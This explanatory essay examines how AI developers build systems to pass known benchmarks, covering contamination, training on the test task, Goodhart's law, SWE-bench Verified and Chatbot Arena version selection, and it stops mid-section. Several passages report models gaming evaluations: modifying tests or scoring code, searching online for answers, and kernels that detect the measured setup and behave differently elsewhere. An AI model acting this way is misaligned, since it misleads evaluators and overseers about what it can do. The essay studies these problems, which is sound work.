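# How developers build AI systems to pass known tests

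## What a test can show, and how building for it changes that

AI developers test their systems to find out what the systems can do and whether they are safe to use. Some tests cover skills, such as writing working code. Others cover safety, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help someone build a weapon, and a few researchers have begun testing for signs of consciousness. Nobody can observe any of these properties directly, so testers score something visible that usually goes along with the property and draw a conclusion from the score. Customers use these scores to choose products, and companies and governments use them to decide whether a system is fit for release.

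Developers usually know beforehand what the testers will score, and they can often produce it without producing the property it is meant to indicate. They may train the system on questions like those in the test, give the testers a special version, or publish only the results that look good. Some do these things without meaning to deceive anyone, because they believe they are making the product better, and sometimes they are right.

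The *builder* is the company or team that makes and trains the AI system. The *target property* is what the tester wants to establish, and the *criterion* is the observable sign that the tester scores in its place. For example, a builder might say that its new model can reason through mathematics, and cite the model's score on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. GSM8K is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how a benchmark is put together. The phenomenon of interest, which is the target property here, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, and the criterion is an exact match with the answer key, which earns the model a point.

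A language model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The builder has it guess each next word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each guess a program adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. To make the model useful, the builder then trains it on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, and the builder grades them and adjusts the numbers to favor answers like those with high grades. To test the model, a script sends it the questions, compares its answers with the key and reports the share that match. Builders repeatedly test many trial versions during development and keep the ones that score well.

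A test can affect the model at several steps in development. GSM8K's questions are on public websites, so some may end up in the training text, which is called *contamination*. The builder can also write thousands of new word problems in the same style and train on those, which is called *training on the test task*. Even a builder that does neither still selects for GSM8K performance if it keeps the trial version that scored highest on it.

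What a correct answer shows depends on how the model was trained. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computer security. The tester gives the model a program with a flaw that it must exploit to get a hidden piece of information. If that exact task was in the training data, the model may write out the solution from memory, which would not show whether it could discover a flaw that nobody had described before.

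A test can also fail to measure the property it is meant to measure when no developer is building for it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. As an example of a mismatch that is easy to miss, they describe a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on the exam does not predict success with awkward numbers. Yet researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

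In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. The ranking from BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. A builder that improves its model's reasoning may therefore raise its bias score, and report the improvement in good faith, without having done anything about bias.

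### Gaming and improvement

*Builder gaming* means making a system meet a test's criterion by means that do not give it the target property, whether or not the builder intends to deceive. The definition is hard to apply because nearly everything a competent builder does raises scores, and much of that work is honest.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. A person who responds to a test is improving if the response changes both the result and the underlying property, and gaming if it changes only the result. In the paper's example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, those applicants have improved. If good engineers merely happen to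 contribute more, the extra contributions have changed only the screening result. The company can't tell the two cases apart from an applicant's record, because the applicant does the same thing in both.

The same ambiguity applies when a developer trains its model on ten thousand new word problems. The practice may teach the model to reason, or it may only teach it to recognize word problems and apply a handful of recipes, and its GSM8K score goes up in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a test that reliably rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal structure that links the measured features to the property being tested, so a tester can't avoid that work by devising a clever scoring rule.

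Most real cases mix real improvement with gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) models them by sorting the features that a test measures into two kinds, those where a change is real improvement and those where it is only gaming. The tester sees the total change in score, but only the improvement counts toward the true qualification. Suppose a system's real skill is worth 50 points and the pass mark is 70. If the builder adds 8 points through better training and 15 by drilling the format of the answers, the tester sees 73 and passes a system whose skill is worth 58. In this model, the plain test works well unless gaming is an easier way to gain points than real improvement.

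Testers cannot observe the property directly, so they check whether the behaviour persists on cases the builder could not foresee. A model that has learned to reason should do well on problems in an unfamiliar form, while one that has only learned to answer GSM8K questions should do badly. Carrying behaviour over to new situations is called *generalisation*, and testers check for it with a *held-out test*, which the builder does not use for training or for any decision during development.

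Researchers have claimed for nearly a decade that speech recognition systems can transcribe recordings at a human level. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tested such systems on audio that conflicted with the benchmark's official transcript. The highest scorers on two public benchmarks commonly produced the official transcript anyway, rather than what was in the audio. They had picked up acoustic cues that marked a recording as belonging to the benchmark, and had tied the expected answers to those cues.

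A program can fail on new cases without having gamed the test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. Each round produced a new version, which was kept if it beat the current one. Of 53 apparent wins, 16 (30%) failed to carry over to configurations outside the measured set. Some of the winning programs checked which configuration they were running in, ran fast in the measured one, and were slow or gave wrong results without an error elsewhere. Other failures were ordinary overfitting, and some were benign, so Gallego wants the transfer rate, the share of wins that carry over, published only with a grade for the mechanism behind each failure. He also found that held-out cases remain useful only when nobody can list the possibilities in advance. If the secret cases can only come from, say,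 four standard sizes, a program can have a special branch for each.

How widely a skill must apply before it counts as improvement depends on what the builder claims. If training makes a model better at fixing the kinds of bugs in one coding benchmark, the builder can honestly report that gain, but presenting it as general programming ability can be gaming. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) objects to that broader claim. It accepts a large and consistent gap between a frontier system and a small one as reasonable shorthand for a difference in ability, but not a gain on a single benchmark as proof of general coding skill, least of all when the builder optimised the model for that benchmark.

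In *model gaming*, the model exploits the scoring without its builder arranging it. NIST, the US standards institute, collected cases of this in 2025. METR, an evaluation organisation, had seen models raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, another outside evaluator, had caught models searching the internet for the answers, and when it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST holds that any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of the measurement, whether or not the model understood that it was cheating.

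Responsibility depends partly on whether someone asked for a system's special behavior on a test or selection produced it, but the line between the two is blurry. Nobody told the models in Gallego's loop to act adversarially, but a person chose to keep whatever scored highest in every round. If a builder runs such a loop and ships the winner, the builder's own selection produced the special branch for the test, even if no engineer asked for it.

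### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists met this problem decades before anyone benchmarked a language model. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The British authorities had adopted a new approach in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Charles Goodhart, a British economist who saw that approach up close, described running it as troublesome and at times unhappy.

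He first presented that paper at a Sydney conference in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year and identifies it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A first-person account in Goodhart's voice, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the sentence as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In the interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he also calls it a throwaway line. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

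Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar conclusion a little earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) says the two men made their discoveries independently, Campbell first. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

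Campbell gives the example of Texarkana, in the United States, where schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, and that they had achieved it. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but Campbell added that people still disagreed about whether it would have been acceptable to coach the pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI researchers now have the same disagreement about language models.

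The two laws overlap without being identical. Goodhart's concerns a correlation that fails under pressure, for whatever reason, while Campbell's concerns people who have something to gain. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under the first name:

- In the *regressional* form, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise.
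- In the *extremal* form, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- In the *causal* form, whoever relies on the measure intervenes in a way that cuts the link between measure and goal, as a teacher does by altering grades.
- In the *adversarial* form, someone else with different aims acts on the measure in the knowledge of how it will be used. This is the form closest to Campbell's law.

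Builder gaming in the full sense belongs to the adversarial form, but the regressional form affects every builder. Suppose a team trains fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, and skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores. If both follow a bell curve, a winner that scores 10 points above the average can be expected to be only 5 points above it in skill, and its score will tend to drop by 5 points on a fresh test. The published score is therefore too high, even though the team hid nothing and trained on nothing it should not have.

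### What a pass is worth

A calculation shows how much evidence is lost when builders build for the test. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters. If 1,000 out of 2,000 systems have the target property, the chance that a given system has it is 50% before any test. Suppose systems with the property pass the test 90% of the time and systems without it pass 10% of the time. Then 900 systems with the property pass, along with 100 that lack it. Of these 1,000 passing systems, 90% have the property, so a pass raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

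Suppose the builders of half the systems without the property now build for the test, and systems built this way pass 95% of the time. Those 500 systems produce 475 passes, and the other 500 still produce 50. The test now passes 900 systems with the property and 525 without it, so the probability that a passing system has the property is 900 out of 1,425, or 63%. If all 1,000 systems without the property are built for the test, 950 of them pass and the probability falls to 900 out of 1,850, or 49%, which makes a pass slight evidence against the property.

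A pass multiplies the odds that a system has the property by the ratio of the pass rate among systems with the property to the pass rate among systems without it. A ratio of 9 is strong evidence for the property, a ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

| Share of systems without the property that are built for the test | Pass rate among systems without the property | Ratio of pass rates | Probability of the property after a pass | Probability after a fail |
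|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 4.9 | 83% | 11% |
| 25% | 31.3% | 2.9 | 74% | 13% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.7 | 63% | 17% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 1.2 | 55% | 28% |
| 100% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% | 67% |

Most of the loss in the test's value as evidence occurs while few systems are built for it. When only a tenth of the systems without the property are built for the test, the likelihood ratio already drops from 9 to about 5. The loss also matters more when the property was unlikely to begin with. If the starting probability is 10%, a pass raises it to 50% when no systems are built for the test, but only to 16% when half the systems without the property are.

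The reversal in the bottom row is fragile, because it occurs only when more than 94% of the systems without the property are built for the test, and it assumes that the builders of systems with the property don't build for the test. If those builders do so too, and their systems also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 50%. If the property still helps a little and their systems pass 99% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 51% and a fail lowers it to 17%. The test is then almost worthless, but a pass no longer lowers the probability. In the bottom row, a fail raises the probability because it suggests that nobody prepared the system for the test.

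A worthless pass seems to be a more common danger than a misleading one. Miller and colleagues assume, as most work in this area does, that whoever faces a test takes the action with the greatest net benefit. Gaming raises the chance of a pass by 85 percentage points for a builder whose system lacks the property, and by at most 9 for a builder whose system has it. If the effort of gaming equals a fifth of the value of a pass, only the first builder will game the test, and the reversal follows. But this requires that builders know which kind of system they have, and that gaming takes enough effort to deter some of them. Neither condition seems typical of a public benchmark, because practising on similar questions takes little effort and a team that is unsure of its model has good reason to do some.

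Nobody knows what share of developers game tests, though that is the number that matters most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gaming across many models by comparing each model's estimated capability on benchmarks that developers might optimise for with its estimated capability on other benchmarks. The first estimate was higher by an average of 0.12 units on the study's scale, but random divisions of the benchmarks gave differences almost as large, so the study found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting. This result is a good reason not to treat every high score as a trick. However, an average can hide a few developers who game heavily, and the comparison would miss gaming that raised scores equally on both sets of benchmarks.

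### What gaming requires

A builder can game a test only if it knows the criterion, has the means to meet it, and has a reason to do so. In the calculation, knowledge and reason largely determine how many systems are built for the test, and the means determine how often such a system passes. If any of the three is entirely missing, the pass rate among systems without the property returns to 10%.

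Builders can usually find out what a test contains, because most benchmarks are public. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out, publication lets others reproduce and check a result. A tester who keeps the questions secret gives up some of that benefit. Secrecy also may not stop builders from targeting the test, since a builder who can submit many versions and see a score for each learns what the test rewards without reading the questions. The loop in Gallego's experiment used this kind of feedback.

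How a developer can build a system to pass a test depends on what counts as passing. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review relied at least partly on exact matching, and a model can match an answer by recalling it. If a product is judged by its behaviour during an inspection, its builder can install a defeat device, a mechanism that recognises the test and makes the product behave better there than in use. Signs of consciousness may be the easiest to produce, because a model trained on human writing can imitate the way people talk about their feelings. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this difficulty the gaming problem.

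*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool, and passing a test can be worth a great deal to a company whether or not its system has the property being tested. Campbell thought that the stakes attached to a number predicted its corruption better than its safeguards did. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people distrusted the vote count and trusted the census, rightly in his view. Votes brought jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the city's census figures to make political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

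## Training a model for a known benchmark

Information about a public benchmark can enter a model through contamination, training on the test task, or repeated tuning to the public score. Contamination can come from exact copies of test questions or from paraphrases, such as a reworded question on a study website.

Careful developers search their training data for copies of test items and remove them, which is called decontamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared each of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K. The developers looked for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates, and paraphrases.

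A search like this can catch copies and paraphrases, but not training on the test task or tuning to the score. For example, a new word problem about a baker's loaves isn't a copy of a GSM8K problem about ducks' eggs. A filter strict enough to remove it would remove nearly every arithmetic word problem, including those any model should learn from.

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training several trial models on different mixtures of text, testing each on the benchmark, and using the mixture that scores best. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give two examples. Google chose the training mixture for Gemma, and Meta the one for Llama 3, by extensively comparing benchmark scores. Searching the training text won't reveal this tuning, because the benchmark influences only which text is chosen, and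 none of that text has to resemble a test question.

### Test questions in the training data

Outside testers usually can't see a model's training text, so they have to infer contamination from its output. Some researchers check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the test questions. Others give it the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest. Both signs are ambiguous, because a model can assign high probability to a question it hasn't memorised, and it can often guess much of the second half of a question from the first.

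*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter method on base models, which have had only the text-prediction stage of training. The researchers show the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answers. A base model goes on to produce more questions in the same format. The researchers count a test item as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which were in the input. In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, then wrote out the next four problems in test-set order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typo from the original, "examble".

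By this measure, 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had leaked to the ERNIE model. For DeepSeek's base model, the figures were 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers then recalculated each model's ordinary scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
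|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the correction, the model with the highest average has the lowest. The corrected scores overstate the effect of contamination, though, because a model could have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. The ERNIE model's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, but 3.66 is not a measure of its ability to program. The correction can also miss contamination, because a model may not recite a question it trained on.

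The comparison suggests that builders can avoid leaks on this scale. DeepSeek and Tencent presumably train on much the same web data as Baidu, but their models lost 1.5 points or less. A model that recites problems in test-set order was probably trained on the test file itself, but its output isn't enough to establish whether anyone included the file on purpose.

Models can also pick up test content in later training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer terminal, and checks the work with hidden tests. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list its instructions, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. While working normally, it cited at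 least one such unstated rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

An automated judge did that counting, and a model might guess some of the rules, such as vocal ranges, which are in any harmony textbook. The same paper cites stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model kept following the old rule.

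Rewording the questions is an easier check. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded school science questions from the ARC benchmark, and two small models became less accurate. The models may have memorised the original wording, or they may be sensitive to changes in wording generally. The check would also miss a model trained on paraphrases of the questions, because it could already answer them in several wordings.

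### The two faults of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon adopted it as a standard measure of programming skill. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of contamination and flawed tests, of which only contamination relates to training.

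The projects are public, so AI developers that collect open-source code also collect the bug reports and the fixes. To look for signs of this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a description and its fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The evidence is enough to show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many.

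Some of the benchmark's tests would be flawed even if no model had ever trained on it. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that is not in the description. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that was not in the description.

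The 59.4% covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests would tend to be concentrated, but it is easy to misquote as a figure for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That is still a lot for a set that experts had already screened, but it is more consistent with the earlier view of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that the benchmark's error rate was relatively low.

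Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't cancel out, because flawed tests favor models that have already seen the tasks. A model that has seen the fix may remember the name `get_annotation`, which a model new to the task has little chance of guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

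If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without that knowledge would be about 84%. The best reported score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Further gains near that limit would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, as OpenAI also concluded.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Eight months later, *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, still described SWE-bench Verified as the de facto standard.

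### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They wanted to know how much it distorts comparisons between models.

They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion adjustable numbers, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge with four answer options per question. They divided the models at November 2023, because from about then builders' technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into the first stage of training. Models that use more computation in training also score better, so the researchers had to compare old and new models at equal computation. They fitted this equation:

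A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, r is the score it would get by guessing, and c is the level of log C below which models do no better than guessing. The slope α is how fast accuracy rises with computation above that level, and ε is random noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation.

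Newer models had a large advantage over older ones on both MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the advantage had almost disappeared. Older models had improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

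The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead on purpose. They gave copies of older models the extra training and compared them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared again when both groups received further training.

| Lead in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same comparison after equal training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
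| Older models with extra training over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same comparison after equal training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Giving models the same extra training changes how whole families of models rank. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, accuracy rose with computation in much the same way for all three. The apparent gain in accuracy since November 2023, for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

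Practice also affects forecasts of what larger models will do. Models usually score at chance on MMLU up to a certain size and then improve sharply, which can look like the sudden emergence of a new ability. After practice on 64,000 examples, the older models began to improve with about a seventeenth of the computation they had needed without it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that testers give every model the same preparation, instead of trying to work out which builders have already done some. They compare this to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and in time everyone took it up.

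The correction works well for models that anyone can download and train. If a company only sells access to its model, the company would have to cooperate. The correction shows which model is the better starting point for further training. A customer who will use a model as it comes may care very little that a rival could match it after training on 600,000 practice problems.

### Newly written parallel tests

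A tester who can't retrain the model can write new questions instead. The best-known example is GSM1k (2024), which *Excess Separability* (2026) describes as 1,000 new problems that match GSM8K's in how many people solve them, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The more readily a model could generate GSM8K's own questions, the larger its drop tended to be, although this accounted for only about a third of the variation in the models' rankings.

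A lower score on a parallel test doesn't prove that the model memorised the original problems. The new problems may be harder in some unnoticed way, or the model may have adapted to the style of the originals without memorising any.

The recent successors to GSM1k mostly test programming. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so developers can't pick up the solutions by collecting the projects' code. The tests check how the program behaves and don't require a particular implementation, which also deals with the `get_annotation` problem.

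DeepSWE's first version came out around June 2026, and by October another group had published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 DeepSWE tasks. A typical change requires lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and modified tasks with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

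If the modified tasks are no harder than the originals, DeepSWE lost part of its value as a benchmark within about five months, even though its makers designed it to resist contamination. But the modified tasks may well be harder. The score drops would be easier to interpret if we also knew how skilled programmers, or a model that finished training before DeepSWE existed, did on both versions.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended. It turned off web tools for the models that ran in their developers' own software, which stops them from looking up a fix during the test but doesn't remove the effect of fixes they saw in training. It also tested three models with three scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. One model, Inkling, scored from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread almost as large as the biggest drop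 on GSM1k. A fresh test therefore has to keep the scaffold fixed, or a change of software can look like evidence of contamination. The other two models each solved more than 95% of the 642 tasks with every scaffold, so the new version can already do little to distinguish strong models.

### Whether practice teaches the skill

Developers can reasonably defend training on the test task by arguing that practice is how anyone learns. The equal-training experiment shows that practice can explain the newer models' lead, but that practice could also have taught them something. When older models gained 22 points on GSM8K from training on extra problems, some of that gain may well have been mathematical skill.

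For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues were able to separate the skill from the test format. MMLU normally lists four options and has the model pick one. In cloze format, the model is given only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers it rates as the most likely continuation. The newer models' lead then fell to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then did the reverse with ARC and with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Testers usually give both in cloze format, and newer models had no significant lead on either in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

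Practice had therefore taught the newer models a real skill, answering multiple-choice questions, which carried over to benchmarks other than MMLU. Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of their lead, since having memorised MMLU's answers wouldn't help with ARC. But people use MMLU to measure knowledge, and the newer models didn't seem to know more. By the standard of Miller and colleagues, the practice improved the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions but gamed MMLU as a test of knowledge.

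In extreme cases, practising for a benchmark can raise a model's scores and teach it almost nothing else. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and HELM Lite, a collection of tests. The researchers deliberately overfitted GPT-2 to nine of the tests, then tried it on one they had held out. It got strong leaderboard scores from the tests it had practised but had no meaningful ability to generalise. A model can therefore score well without the skill a test is meant to measure, though a serious commercial model is unlikely to lack that skill so completely.

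The coding results are more mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 68% of the modified tasks, so recall of the originals can't account for most of its score. But *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence that gains on one coding task may not transfer to related ones, and that code that passes a benchmark's tests can fail the broader tests developers use.

The most informative evidence would come from testing the same model before and after the practice, on both the known benchmark and a new test of the same skill. Suppose practice raises the benchmark score by 20 points. If the score on the new test rises by 15, the builder has good evidence that the model learned the skill. If it rises by 2, most of the gain was specific to the benchmark. Comparing the two gains also removes much of the doubt about GSM1k and MaxxBench, because a new test that happens to be harder is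 harder both before and after practice. But usually only the builder has the earlier version of the model, so outside testers need the builder's help to make this comparison.

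## Giving the testers a different product

A developer can also get a better result without improving the product it releases, by controlling what the testers see. It can test many versions in private and publish only the best score, or submit a special version for testing that customers never get.

### Picking the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for rating players from the results of their matches. Each model has a strength π, and the chance that model i beats model j is:

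P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The site converts these strengths to a rating scale like the one in chess. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Visitors ask new questions every day, so a builder can't memorise the test, but it can still choose which version of its model to publish.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 2 million of these matches, covering 243 models. They found that LMArena let some developers enter several unreleased versions at once under anonymous names, see the scores, and publish only the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta entered between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google entered in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The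 researchers found none from academic labs.

These counts are approximate, because the researchers identified each model's builder by asking the model who had made it. The counts also cover only the three months before a major Meta release, so Meta may look more unusual than it was. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

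The highest of many private scores is partly luck, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because each version happens to get different questions and voters. If the luck follows a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score, on average, about two standard deviations above its true level.

The number of points gained by picking the best of several versions depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points.

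| Equally good versions tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard deviations | Points gained if one standard deviation is 11 | Points gained if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the two estimates are compatible if the Cohere copies had about a fifth as many votes. Both estimates imply a small gain in votes won, but a small gain can still change a model's rank, since four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

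Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objects that the result depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose themselves, and the objection seems right. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the estimate from the identical copies.

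Real versions differ in quality, however, so a builder can gain more than luck alone would give it. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, although the margins of error overlapped a little. LMArena considers this kind of gain legitimate because a good benchmark should help builders find their best model. It adds that the part of the gain due to luck fades as new votes come in.

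The bonus may fade too slowly to help people who read the announcement. If the old votes stay in the average, an 11-point bonus earned over 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 new votes. Builders publicise their scores on the day of release, when the bonus is largest.

LMArena and the researchers also disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any builder could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself tested nine. But it also promised that its future policy would explicitly allow several versions, which suggests the earlier rules did not make this clear.

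The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of the losing versions, and to limit how many versions a builder can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena (2025) adopted neither proposal in the policy it issued that September. But if a model was tested before release, LMArena does mark its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### What the 112% gain measures

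Private versions also give a builder more of the visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one entry to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old questions are useful because some are asked again, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

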